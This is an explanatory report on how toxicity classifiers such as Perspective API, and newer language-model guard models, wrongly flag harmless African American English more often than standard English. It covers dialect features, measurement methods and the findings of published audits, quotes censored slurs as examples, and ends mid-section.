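# Dialect Bias in Toxicity Classifiers and Language-Model Moderators

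## Dialects, toxicity classifiers and language-model moderators

Online platforms use software to screen posts for abuse, and some of that software flags harmless writing in African American English (AAE) more often than comparable writing in standard English. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from Perspective API, a free toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The service gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95%, although in AAE "his ass" can simply mean "him", with no insult intended. Similarly, the greeting "What's up, bro!" scored 7%, while "Wussup, n\*gga!" scored 90%.

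The researchers chose these examples to make a point, so the examples show that such a gap can occur but not how often. Jigsaw has since replaced the model that produced the scores, and nobody can query the 2019 version today.

### African American English

A dialect is a variety of a language that a community shares, with regular patterns of grammar, vocabulary and pronunciation. Everyone speaks at least one. Standard American English (SAE), the variety that American schools and media treat as the norm, is also a dialect, and it makes up most of the text that developers use to train language software.

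AAE is common among African Americans, but Sap and colleagues stress that other people also use it and that many African Americans use it only in some settings or never. A post in AAE is therefore weak evidence of its author's race. People write AAE as well as speak it, and on social media they often do so to signal a cultural identity, so it appears in the text that classifiers process.

Linguists call AAE rule-governed because a sentence in it can be ungrammatical. For example, habitual *be* marks a repeated action, so "She be working Saturdays" means that she usually works on Saturdays. "She be working right now" is a mistake because it describes what she is doing at the moment. SAE has no marker reserved for habits and uses the simple present, "She works Saturdays".

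Copula absence, the dropping of *is* or *are*, also has limits. "He late" is grammatical in AAE and means "He is late". AAE speakers drop the verb roughly where SAE speakers could shorten it to *'s* or *'re*. They do not drop *is* from "I know where he is", where it cannot be shortened.

In negative concord, several negative words express a single negation, so "She didn't tell nobody nothing" means that she didn't tell anybody anything. Standard Spanish works similarly. Stressed *been* marks something that began long ago and still holds, so "They BEEN married" means that they have been married for a long time and still are. A reader who knows only SAE may well think the marriage is over.

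None of these constructions is hostile, but the vocabulary is harder for an outsider to judge. The greeting above contains a reclaimed slur, a word that members of the group it once targeted now use among themselves to express solidarity, pride or familiarity. The word is still offensive when an outsider uses it, and the text of a post often doesn't show whether the writer belongs to the group.

### How a toxicity classifier works

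A toxicity classifier is a model that learns from human-labelled text to score how likely a post is to be toxic, offensive, abusive or hateful. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (Garg, Masud and colleagues, 2022) describes building one as a series of steps, and bias against a dialect can enter at more than one of them.

Builders of toxicity classifiers start by collecting posts. According to a figure cited by Garg and colleagues, harmful material makes up no more than 3% of tweets, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about 300 harmful ones at most. Each of the other 9,700 would cost just as much to label. Most builders therefore search for keywords, topics or accounts that they expect to yield abuse, and this choice also determines whose ordinary language gets into the data.

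Several people then usually rate each collected post, and the builders merge their ratings into one label. For one public dataset, Jigsaw asked 5,000 crowd-workers to rate about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The annotators behind Perspective saw only the text, with no information about the author. Their instructions did not quite match Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and that will probably drive somebody out of the conversation. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) points out that this definition sets two conditions, while the annotation scheme let raters mark a comment as toxic if it met either one. Rudeness alone was therefore enough, and a rater who did not know the AAE use of "his ass" could easily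 have thought it rude.

During training, software converts each post into numbers, the model produces a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal weights to reduce the difference between that score and the human label. It repeats this many times over the whole dataset. The model isn't given a grammar of AAE or an explanation of what makes a post insulting, so it learns whatever word patterns tend to go with the label "toxic". It also learns any mistake that the annotators made consistently.

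The finished model gives every new post a score. Perspective's scores run from 0 to 1, so the 95% above is a score of 0.95. This does not mean that 95 readers in 100 would object, and it does not measure how severe the offence is. Hartmann and colleagues explain that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a test set in which half the comments were toxic, which is true of hardly any real platform. The score is based only on the post's first 501 characters, not on who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what.

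To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system flags a post. Perspective left this choice to its users. In VentureBeat's *How bias creeps into the AI designed to detect toxicity*, Jigsaw mentioned "the high toxicity thresholds that most Perspective users employ". Researchers have often used 0.5 or 0.7, sometimes without reporting which, so two studies of the same posts can produce different counts of flagged posts. The platform also decides what happens to a flagged post. On forums that ran the Discourse software, for instance, administrators could set one threshold for warning users before they posted and another for sending a post to a human moderator.

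Every threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless post that the system flags, and a false negative is a toxic post that it lets through. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives. At a threshold of 0.7, the system wrongly flags "I saw his ass yesterday" but passes "I saw him yesterday", which means the same thing. Moving the threshold hardly helps, because any value between 0.06 and 0.95 still separates these two sentences, and a value above 0.95 would let through a lot of real abuse.

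The same thing can happen across many posts. Suppose a platform receives 1,000 harmless posts in each dialect, and 20 of the SAE posts but 60 of the AAE posts score above its threshold (the numbers are invented). The platform applies the same threshold to everyone, but AAE writers get three times as many false positives.

### Perspective API from 2017

Researchers have studied Perspective more than any other classifier, and its history affects how far the older findings still apply. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 after a collaboration with Wikimedia. It was free, fast and better documented than most such tools. The New York Times, Vox Media and OpenWeb built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw (2021) reported that it was handling 500 million requests a day by February 2021.

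Academics came to depend on it as well. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Researchers mainly tested it against labelled data in 83 of them, used it to measure online discussion in 50, and used it to grade the output of language models in 61. Another 29 concern its use as a filter, where developers discard the text that Perspective flags and train a language model on the rest. Google and DeepMind have both reported doing this. If the filter wrongly discards harmless AAE, the language model is trained on less of the dialect, so an old classifier's mistakes can affect the systems that replace it.

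Much of the published criticism of automated moderation concerns Perspective, partly because Jigsaw released so much material for critics to work with. Hartmann and colleagues seem right to warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than closed competitors that outsiders could not inspect.

The replacement of the 2019 English model is hard to date. Sap and colleagues described that model as a convolutional neural network, a design that picks up on short runs of neighbouring words. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) instead describes a large multilingual model that Jigsaw trained and then compressed into a smaller convolutional network for each language. The large model was based on BERT, a Google language model that represents each word in light of the words around it. A newer design, which works directly on the bytes of the text without a fixed vocabulary, went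 live on 9 December 2021. Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) report in *A New Generation of Perspective API* that this launch covered ten additional languages and left the models for existing languages, including English, unchanged. They planned to move those languages to the new design later.

Rescoring old text gives firmer evidence of change. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 100,000 English prompts that other researchers had scored with Perspective before September 2020 and rescored them in February 2023. The number of prompts classed as toxic at a threshold of 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, and the average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19. Because the text was the same, the model must have changed. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but told users it could not announce all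 of them.

Pozzobon and colleagues did not rescore the AAE sentence, and their results give reasons to expect either a lower or a higher score for a sentence like it by 2023. Scores fell overall, but 232 prompts rose above the toxicity threshold, and the steepest increases were in text with slurs or profanity. For example, the score for a harmless line about people having made "assloads of animated shorts" rose from 0.14 to 0.60.

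### Language-model moderators and guard models

A language-model moderator is a large language model that judges posts against a policy. An operator gives it the post and a written description of what the platform forbids, and the model returns a judgment, sometimes with a reason. A classifier learns its definition of toxicity from thousands of human labels, whereas much of a language-model moderator's definition can be written in a paragraph that anyone with access can read and edit. An operator who wants to protect harmless AAE might add a sentence to the instructions, although the model may not follow it. The owner of a classifier would have to collect new labels and retrain the model.

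A language-model moderator may be a general-purpose model given a suitable prompt, or a guard model, which is a language model fine-tuned (trained further) to classify text as safe or unsafe. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) compares four systems built for moderation, which differ considerably in where the policy is specified and what they output.

| System | Developer | Policy | Output |
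|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard 3 | Meta | 14 hazard categories from a public industry taxonomy | Safe or unsafe, with a category |
| ShieldGemma | Google | Written policy supplied with the post | Probability that the post violates the policy |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 13 kinds of harm, built in through the training data | Yes-or-no answers on harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals |
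| Omni-Moderation | OpenAI | Fixed set of categories | A score for each category |

A moderator that "reads a policy" still resembles the older technology in some ways. ShieldGemma calculates its probability from the relative weight it gives to "Yes" and "No" as its next word, and somebody must still pick a threshold; Chance and Chang used 0.5. Omni-Moderation's scores need thresholds too. WildGuard's list of harms shaped its training, but an operator cannot trace a verdict back to an item on the list. Its developers also designed it mainly to check conversations between people and chatbots, which is a different task from moderating a forum. Even where the policy is a plain prompt, Hartmann and colleagues note, the power to define harm has only moved to whoever writes the prompt, and operators track versions of their prompts no more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of its models.

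Still, critics can check a decision against a written policy. LlamaGuard 3's hate category covers text that "demeans or dehumanizes people on the basis of their sensitive, personal characteristics". "I saw his ass yesterday" doesn't do that, so a model that applied the category faithfully would let it pass. Chance and Chang argue the same for slurs that members of a community use among themselves. But the model has to recognise the AAE construction before it can apply the rule correctly, and the policy doesn't describe AAE grammar, so the model has to learn it from its training text.

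The shift from classifiers to language models began in earnest around the end of 2023. Meta published the first Llama Guard that December, and ShieldGemma, WildGuard and Omni-Moderation followed in 2024. Perspective, an older classifier, still runs alongside them.

In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw says it will keep Perspective active until 31 December 2026 and then shut it down, with no direct help for users who need to migrate. On that timetable, the service is still running, but it stopped taking requests for access or larger quotas after February 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing Perspective because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

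After Perspective closes, researchers will not be able to run new dialect tests on it or repeat old ones. Some comparisons will remain possible because Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains scores and record identifiers but not the posts, so anyone studying how Perspective treated a particular dialect will first have to recover the text from the original datasets, some of which have already lost posts.

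## How dialect bias is measured

To measure how often a classifier mistakes dialect for abuse, researchers need thousands of posts sorted by dialect. People do not label their own tweets as AAE, so researchers usually sort them with a dialect estimator, a statistical model that gives the probability that a text belongs to a given dialect. Much of the work on toxicity classifiers relies on a single estimator, built from tweets and US census data.

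### The dialect estimator

Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016), in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, inferred dialect from where people tweeted. They started with an archive of 16 billion messages from 2013. About 90 million of these had coordinates inside a US census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. To keep casual conversation, they dropped retweets, tweets with links or several hashtags, and authors with 1,000 or more followers. This left 59.2 million tweets from 2.8 million users.

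For each tweet, Blodgett and colleagues looked up the shares of non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census block group it was sent from, then averaged these shares over all of a user's tweets. Someone who sent half their tweets from an area that was 90% Black and half from one that was 50% Black would get a Black share of 70%. They prefer to treat these averages as a rough proxy for the demographics of the author and the neighbourhood, because reading them as probabilities of the author's race would take strong assumptions.

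The estimator then connects the census figures to words using four topics, one for each census group. A topic is a list of words with a probability for each. The estimator is a mixed-membership model, which means that the words in one tweet can come from several topics. Each tweet has its own mixture of topics, which is usually close to its author's census figures but also depends on the tweet's words. A tweet from a mostly Black neighbourhood can end up mainly in the white topic if its words fit better there.

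Nobody knows at the start which topic a word came from. The fitting procedure guesses, then goes through the corpus 300 times and reassigns every word. The probability that it assigns word w, in tweet m by user u, to topic k is proportional to:

[N(w,k) + β/V] / [N(k) + β] × [N(m,k) + α·π(u,k)] / [N(m) + α]

The first fraction measures how typical the word is of the topic. N(w,k) counts how often the word is currently assigned to topic k, N(k) is the number of words in that topic, V is the vocabulary size and β is a smoothing constant. The second fraction measures how much of the rest of the tweet belongs to topic k. N(m) is the number of other words in the tweet, and N(m,k) is the number of those assigned to topic k. The constant α controls how strongly the fraction is adjusted towards π(u,k), the census share of the corresponding group in the user's neighbourhood. Blodgett and colleagues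 set α to 10, which gives the neighbourhood as much influence on the second fraction as ten words of text. Their tweets averaged about nine words. They describe the choice of α as inherently difficult.

A tweet's score for AAE is the share of its words that belong to the African American topic, averaged over the last 50 rounds. A score of 0.8 means that about four-fifths of the words fit the topic. Later papers call the score a probability, but it is not the probability that the author is Black.

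Blodgett and colleagues compared the topic with features of AAE that linguists had already documented, and found that it clearly captured the dialect. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were at least as common in the African American topic as in the others, and "talmbout" ("talking about") was about 810 times as common. Habitual *be* before a verb appeared about 12 times as often in tweets by users aligned with the African American topic as in tweets by white-aligned users. However, habitual *be* and the two other constructions they tested were most frequent in tweets that scored between 0.7 and 0.8 for the topic and became rarer above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter.

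The usual cut-off is 0.8, just above that peak, but studies that use it may be comparing different sets of tweets because they apply it differently. Blodgett and colleagues applied it to users, and also required that less than 5% of a user's language come from the Hispanic and Asian topics combined. Blodgett and O'Connor (2017), in *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing*, applied it to single messages, as Sap and colleagues did later. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, applied it to users but allowed up to 10% from the other two topics. All of them used White-aligned English as the comparison group, the category for tweets whose words are typical of mostly white areas.

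### What the estimator misses

Blodgett and O'Connor hesitate to call their two groups "AAE" and "SAE" because the estimator measures which words are associated with which neighbourhoods. In the original corpus, a tweet can score highly partly because of where its author lives. For tweets from elsewhere, such as those in a hate-speech dataset, the estimator has no location data and starts with equal weights on all four topics, so the score depends only on the words.

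The estimator also looks at words one at a time. "He late" is grammatical AAE, but both words are common to all speakers, and the estimator cannot detect the missing verb. Its vocabulary dates from 2013, and if a message contains none of those words, it returns no score, as *Towards a Deep Multi-layered Dialectal Language Analysis* (2022) notes. A dialect-density measure, based on documented features of AAE, can capture grammar but can also miss new usage. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) acknowledges that its density measure covers only features that academics have studied, while speakers keep adding and dropping expressions.

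Many people code-switch, moving between AAE and SAE according to the setting. The estimator allows for this by giving each tweet its own dialect mixture, but the cut-off removes much of this variation. Davidson and colleagues point out that selecting users who mostly write in one variety may exclude those who switch often. A cut-off on single tweets keeps some of these users but drops any tweet that mixes the two varieties evenly. The remaining tweets contain the most distinctive AAE, so the results may not apply to an African American user whose posts contain an occasional AAE feature.

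The Twitter users' race is also unknown. Sap and colleagues compared the estimator's scores with the race that 4,132 Twitter users reported in a survey, and found a correlation of only 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of that weakness is expected because dialect and race only partly overlap. A gap between high-scoring and low-scoring tweets is therefore evidence about dialect, but it does not measure the gap between Black and white users.

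The estimator may rely on the same words as the classifier it is used to test, which is a more awkward problem for toxicity research. Davidson and colleagues found "n\*gga" in about 2.25% of tweets by users aligned with the African American topic and 0.15% of tweets by white-aligned users. Because of this difference, the word raises a tweet's AAE score, and it probably raises the toxicity score as well. Selecting tweets with AAE scores above 0.8 could therefore favour vocabulary that classifiers penalise and make the gap look larger than it is across AAE as a whole. Davidson and colleagues raise this possibility and do not rule it out.

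Message length can also distort the comparison. Blodgett and O'Connor found that 41.7% of messages aligned with the African American topic had five words or fewer. When they tested software that identifies a text's language, they compared messages of similar length. The same precaution would suit tests of toxicity classifiers.

### Three designs

Researchers look for bias in three main ways, using either posts sorted by dialect or sentences written for the purpose. In the formulas below, g is a dialect group, FP is the number of harmless posts the classifier flags, TN is the number of harmless posts it passes, and s is the classifier's score.

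| Design | Formula | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rates on labelled posts | FPR(g) = FP(g) / [FP(g) + TN(g)] | The labels are equally accurate in both dialects |
| Flag rates on unlabelled posts | FR(g) = flagged posts(g) / all posts(g) | The same share of posts is toxic in both dialects |
| Score differences on matched pairs | D = mean of [s(AAE version) − s(SAE version)] | The two versions mean the same and differ only in dialect |

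The false positive rate is closest to what users care about, which is the risk that the system will flag a harmless post. It also has a link to a standard definition of fairness, equality of opportunity, which Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Among people who qualify for a favourable outcome, the definition requires that the same share of each group receive it. For a harmless post, the favourable outcome is to stay up without a flag, so the requirement becomes:

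P(flagged | harmless, AAE) = P(flagged | harmless, White-aligned English)

Sap and colleagues apply the definition this way and treat unequal false positive rates as a violation. Because false positive rates cover only harmless posts, a classifier could have equal rates and still miss far more abuse in one dialect than in the other.

Researchers can calculate flag rates without labels, so they can use millions of tweets. Davidson and colleagues drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each group, recorded the share of each sample that a classifier put in a class such as "hate speech", and tested whether the groups' averages differed. They also reported the ratio of the two groups' rates. A ratio of 2 means the classifier flags one group's tweets twice as often.

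The trouble is that a flag rate mixes correct flags with wrong ones. If p is the share of a group's posts that are toxic and recall is the share of those toxic posts that the classifier catches, then:

FR = recall × p + FPR × (1 − p)

In the following invented example, the classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% in both groups.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All posts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
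| Toxic posts | 100 | 40 |
| Toxic posts flagged | 80 | 32 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 45 | 48 |
| Flag rate | 12.5% | 8.0% |

The classifier flags posts from Group A more than one and a half times as often as posts from Group B, although harmless posts are equally likely to be flagged in both groups. Flag rates alone therefore do not show whether error rates differ. If the false positive rate in Group B rose to 9.7%, both groups would have a flag rate of about 12.5%, but harmless posts in Group B would be almost twice as likely to be flagged as those in Group A.

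Matched pairs keep the content the same while changing the dialect. For the two pairs of sentences that Sap and colleagues put through Perspective, the scores differ by 0.89 and 0.83, so the mean difference, D, is 0.86. Researchers can also count how often only the AAE version crosses the threshold, which is closer to what a platform would do. But the result depends on which sentences they choose, and even a very large D does not measure how often such sentences appear in real posts.

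### Biased labels and unequal toxicity

False positive rates are only as accurate as the labels used to calculate them. Suppose that annotators see 1,000 harmless AAE posts and wrongly label 60 of them toxic (these numbers are also invented). A classifier that has learned from similar labels flags all 60, plus 47 of the other 940. Measured against the labels, it has made 47 mistakes in 940 harmless posts, a false positive rate of 5%. In fact it has made 107 mistakes in 1,000, a rate of 10.7%. If the classifier also flags 5% of harmless SAE posts, and the annotators labelled those posts correctly, the measured rates for the two dialects will be equal.

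Garg and colleagues warn that human-labelled test sets can carry annotators' bias into the evaluation. When annotators and the classifier make the same mistake, the measured gap is too small, so a study that still finds a large gap has probably underestimated it. Other labelling errors can make the gap look too large. For instance, if annotators miss real insults in AAE because they do not know the words, the classifier's correct flags on those posts will count as false positives.

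Comparing flag rates across dialects avoids relying on the labels, but it assumes that the dialects are equally toxic on average. Sap and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say that checking it would require a deep understanding of the social norms around profane and toxic speech. Davidson and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out different rates of abuse in their two groups. They expected white-aligned tweets to contain more racist language, since African Americans are so often its targets. If they were right, equal flag rates for racism would already be a sign of bias. They saw no reason to expect a difference for sexism.

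They ran a second comparison using only tweets that contain the same word, such as "b\*tch". This removes the effect of one group using that word more often, but the tweets can still differ in any other way, including what the writer meant by the word.

Unequal toxicity can explain a gap in flag rates only up to the size of the difference in toxicity. When recall and the false positive rate (FPR) are the same in both groups, the gap equals (recall − FPR) multiplied by the difference in p. In the invented example, that is 0.75 × 6 percentage points, or 4.5 points. So if the estimate that harmful material makes up at most 3% of tweets holds for both dialects, a gap of more than 3 points must come at least partly from unequal errors. This reasoning is fairly strong for hate speech but weaker for a broad label such as "offensive", which may apply to many more than 3% of tweets.

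Better statistics alone cannot settle the matter, because checking whether the dialects are equally toxic requires labels, and the first objection is that the labels may be unreliable. Labels from people who know AAE would help with both problems, as would matched pairs if the two versions in each pair are equivalent.

### Synthetic dialect and text by speakers

Writing matched pairs by hand is slow, so some researchers generate the AAE half with software. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for 11 features of AAE. One rule deletes *is* and *are* where AAE grammar allows it, and another turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera". The team also tried a language model that rewrites text in another style, but it sometimes invented or deleted details. Rules mostly preserve the meaning, and a researcher can switch them on one at a time to see which feature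 changes a score.

Three AAE speakers from Atlanta judged each of 2,556 converted sentences. For every rule tested, a majority accepted between 91% and 98% of the changes. Unanimous approval was much less common, at 58% for existential *dey* or *it* ("It's some milk in the fridge"). When speakers later built a test set, they could keep each converted sentence or write their own translation, and they chose to write their own about 31% of the time. Speakers apparently can accept a sentence as grammatical even if they wouldn't say it that way. The rules are also designed to insert as many dialect features as possible, and Ziems and colleagues acknowledge that the result may look exaggerated.

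For toxicity research, VALUE has a more specific weakness. One of its rules inserts constructions with "ass", but the researchers left this rule out of the validation because the speakers found the constructions sensitive. The researchers also used Perspective and another offensive-language classifier to filter out offensive source sentences. The validation therefore omits the kind of sentence that Perspective scored at 95%. VALUE takes its vocabulary from an automatically learned dictionary of 1,988 word pairs and picks at random among the alternatives for each word. The alternatives for "dude" include "n\*gga". If that substitution raises a toxicity score, the test has measured the effect of adding a slur that an AAE speaker might never have used there.

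*Multi-VALUE* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to 189 features and 50 varieties of English, using a database that linguists had compiled. The program applies a dialect's obligatory features wherever it can, its rare features 30% of the time, and those in between 60% of the time. Seventy-two speakers of ten dialects checked the output, and all 92 rules with enough examples to assess were more than 81% accurate. Only one of the 72 spoke urban AAE, so these figures are weak evidence of whether the AAE output as a whole sounds natural.

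Multi-VALUE has no rules for vocabulary, so it tests grammar more cleanly than VALUE does, because a higher toxicity score cannot come from a substituted slur. But a small difference in scores would not show that a classifier is safe for real AAE posts, which also contain slang, dialect spellings and reclaimed slurs. Both systems depend heavily on linguists' interviews with speakers, and people do not always write as they talk or spell as linguists do. For example, some of the Atlanta speakers objected to the spelling "dey" for "there are" and suggested "dey're".

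Some evidence suggests that synthetic text gives roughly the right results on other tasks. In VALUE, a model that classified film reviews as positive or negative was 94.6% accurate on the original sentences, 92.4% on the converted ones and 92.0% on the version that speakers had corrected. Synthetic text overstated the difficulty of Indian English in Multi-VALUE's question-answering test, where one model's score fell by 6.4 points on synthetic text and by 4.9 on text that speakers had corrected. Neither paper makes this comparison for toxicity scores, where one word can matter far more than in a film review, and Multi-VALUE has no speaker-corrected test set for AAE.

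The alternative is to start with what speakers actually said or wrote. *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023) describes a collection of tweets, interviews, song lyrics and posts by verified African American users of a Reddit forum. Four African American annotators who speak African American English (AAE) wrote a standard English counterpart for each text, so only the standard side of each pair was invented. This takes more work, and matching the texts still requires judgment. For example, an annotator has to decide whether to replace a reclaimed slur with "friend" or "man" or leave it out, and that choice may affect the size of the measured gap.

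## What audits of trained classifiers found

In 2019, Sap and colleagues and Davidson and colleagues separately tested classifiers trained on public collections of labelled tweets. Both found that the classifiers treated AAE more harshly than White-aligned English, often by a factor of about two. Later audits tested finished tools that anyone can download or query. They mostly found a gap in the same direction, but their methods make its size harder to interpret.

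### Dialect and the human labels

Sap and colleagues first examined the labels in two popular research datasets. Thomas Davidson and three co-authors published the Davidson dataset, which contains 24,783 tweets, in 2017. They searched Twitter for terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate-speech vocabulary, and crowd-workers labelled the results as hate speech, offensive or neither. Antigoni-Maria Founta and others published the Founta dataset in 2018. It contains about 100,000 tweets that crowd-workers labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these.

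Sap and colleagues calculated how strongly each label correlated with the dialect estimator's AAE score. The correlation was 0.42 for "offensive" in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 for "abusive" in the Founta dataset. The labels for harmless tweets correlated negatively with the score, at −0.41 and −0.31. These correlations are moderate. The AAE score accounts for roughly 18% of the variation in the "offensive" label, for example. Correlations were much weaker for the most serious labels, at −0.06 for hate speech in the Davidson dataset and 0.14 for "hateful" in the Founta dataset.

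To check whether a single common word produced these correlations, the researchers removed every tweet containing a given word and recalculated the correlations, repeating this for each word in the vocabulary. Almost all of the correlations held up. The exception was the correlation for "hateful" in the Founta dataset, which fell from 0.14 to 0.05 without the tweets containing "n\*gga" or its plural. Because the check removed only one word at a time, several words together could still account for a large part of a correlation.

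The correlations also don't show that the labels are wrong. A search for Hatebase terms may have brought in AAE tweets that were unusually offensive, or the annotators may have misjudged harmless ones. Sap and colleagues tested the second possibility in a separate experiment on annotators. Either way, AAE vocabulary in these training datasets appears mostly in tweets labeled toxic.

### How accuracy hid the gap

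Sap and colleagues then trained a neural network on each dataset and tested it on the 15% of tweets they had held back. The network processes each tweet in both directions and learns which words to weigh most heavily. Other kinds of classifier produced the same findings in preliminary trials. Each error rate in the table below is a false positive rate, the share of tweets without a given human label to which the classifier assigned that label.

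| Dataset and dialect | Accuracy | Wrongly called offensive or abusive | Wrongly called hate speech or hateful | Wrongly called "none" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, AAE | 94.3% | 46.3% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Davidson, White-aligned | 87.5% | 9.0% | 3.8% | 7.9% |
| Founta, AAE | 81.4% | 26.0% | 1.7% | 4.2% |
| Founta, White-aligned | 82.7% | 4.5% | 0.8% | 30.5% |

The classifier trained on the Davidson dataset labeled 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets offensive, about five times the rate for White-aligned tweets. Yet its accuracy was almost seven percentage points higher on AAE tweets. A developer who compared only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for AAE writers.

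The classifier could wrongly flag 46.3% of the non-offensive AAE tweets and still make errors on only 5.7% of all AAE tweets because so few tweets in that group had any label other than "offensive". Every false "offensive" counts as an error, so the non-offensive tweets can be at most 12.3% of the total (5.7 divided by 46.3). At least 87% of the AAE tweets must therefore have carried the label "offensive". A program that called every AAE tweet offensive would have been about as accurate on them as the real classifier was on White-aligned tweets, but it would have flagged every non-offensive AAE tweet.

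The same arithmetic makes the exact figure of 46.3% less reliable. The test set had about 3,700 tweets. Even if all of them had been in AAE, fewer than 470 could have been non-offensive, and the real number must be much smaller. Some of those may have been hate speech that the classifier labeled as merely offensive, which is an error but does not flag a harmless post. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because the Founta dataset is four times as large and shows a similar ratio, 26.0% against 4.5%.

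Besides wrongly flagging harmless AAE tweets more often, the Founta classifier missed a larger share of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had labelled abusive, hateful or spam. It classified 30.5% of these as "none", compared with 4.2% for AAE. The pattern was less consistent for hate speech, where false positives were more common for AAE in the Founta dataset but more common for White-aligned English in the Davidson dataset.

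### Flag rates on ordinary tweets

Datasets built by searching for slurs contain far more abuse than normal platform traffic. Both teams therefore also ran their classifiers on the tweets that Blodgett and colleagues had collected by location, which nobody had labelled for toxicity.

Sap and colleagues averaged the probability that each classifier gave to each label. For "offensive", the average was 38.7% on AAE tweets and 18.5% on White-aligned tweets. For "abusive", it was 24.6% and 11.4%. Both averages were slightly more than twice as high on AAE tweets.

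The paper repeated the exercise on 5.4 million tweets from survey participants who had reported their own race, of whom 3,184 were white and 374 were African American. The average for "offensive" was 20.0% for African American users and 13.5% for white users, and the averages for "abusive" were 10.8% and 7.4%. Both ratios are about 1.5. Its abstract gives a figure of "up to two times" for AAE tweets and African American users together, but the higher figure comes from the dialect comparison.

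A smaller gap by race makes sense, since many African Americans tweet mostly in standard English. This gap is also valuable evidence because the estimator was not used to form these two groups, so any words it shares with the classifier cannot have created the gap. The groups may still differ in how often they swear or what they tweet about.

Davidson and colleagues covered more datasets with a simpler model. They trained a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word and short phrase, on each of the five English Twitter datasets with abuse labels that they could get. They chose a simple model because they expected any bias to come mainly from the training data, and because they wanted to avoid ready-made word representations, which might have added biases of their own. They then drew repeated random samples from 1.1 million tweets by AAE-aligned users and 14.5 million by white-aligned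 users. The ratios below come from their unrounded rates.

| Training dataset | Class | AAE tweets flagged | White-aligned tweets flagged | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Racism | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Racism | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0 |
| Waseem | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Waseem | Racism and sexism | 0.2% | 0.1% | 1.1 |
| Davidson | Hate speech | 4.9% | 1.9% | 2.6 |
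| Davidson | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Hate speech | 11.1% | 6.1% | 1.8 |
| Founta | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |
| Founta | Spam | 2.8% | 1.5% | 1.9 |

AAE had the higher flag rate in nine of the 11 classes, and the differences were statistically significant. The ratios are more informative than the significance tests because the researchers chose how many samples to draw, and with enough samples even a trivial difference becomes significant.

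The gap reversed for racism in the classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy dataset, which flagged white-aligned tweets as racist about twice as often as AAE tweets. Davidson and colleagues had expected this, so the classifier may be getting something right. But it flagged only about one in 1,000 AAE tweets and three in 1,000 white-aligned tweets, and its training examples were not representative of racism in general. Most of them were anti-Muslim, and according to Sap and colleagues, a single user wrote 99% of them. The reversal is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

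These are flag rates, so a real difference in abuse could explain part of each gap, but it probably can't explain all of the gap for hate speech. If no more than 3% of tweets in either dialect are hateful, real hate speech can explain at most three percentage points of the Founta classifier's five-point gap. At least 73% of its hate-speech flags on AAE would also be wrong, along with at least half of those on White-aligned English.

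In the Founta dataset, tweets with high AAE scores were slightly less likely to be labeled spam (a correlation of −0.10), yet the classifier flagged ordinary AAE tweets as spam almost twice as often. The classifier evidently did more than reproduce the pattern in the annotators' labels. It may also make more mistakes of every kind on writing that differs from most of its training data.

The two teams used very different models, and one selected its tweets individually while the other selected them by user. Their ratios for "abusive" in the Founta dataset were nearly the same, at about 2.2. For "offensive" in the Davidson dataset, the ratios were 2.1 and 2.7. This similarity supports the view that the training data matter more than the design of the classifier. The results aren't fully independent, though, because both teams used the same dialect estimator and the same collection of tweets.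 When Davidson and colleagues compared only tweets that shared a keyword, most of the gaps shrank.

### What Ghimire's averages can show

*How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025), by an independent researcher, used the same collection of tweets to test toxic-bert, a public classifier from Unitary that is built on Google's BERT and trained on a Jigsaw dataset. It reports that the model scores AAE 1.8 times higher than SAE for toxicity and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate", meaning hatred of a group.

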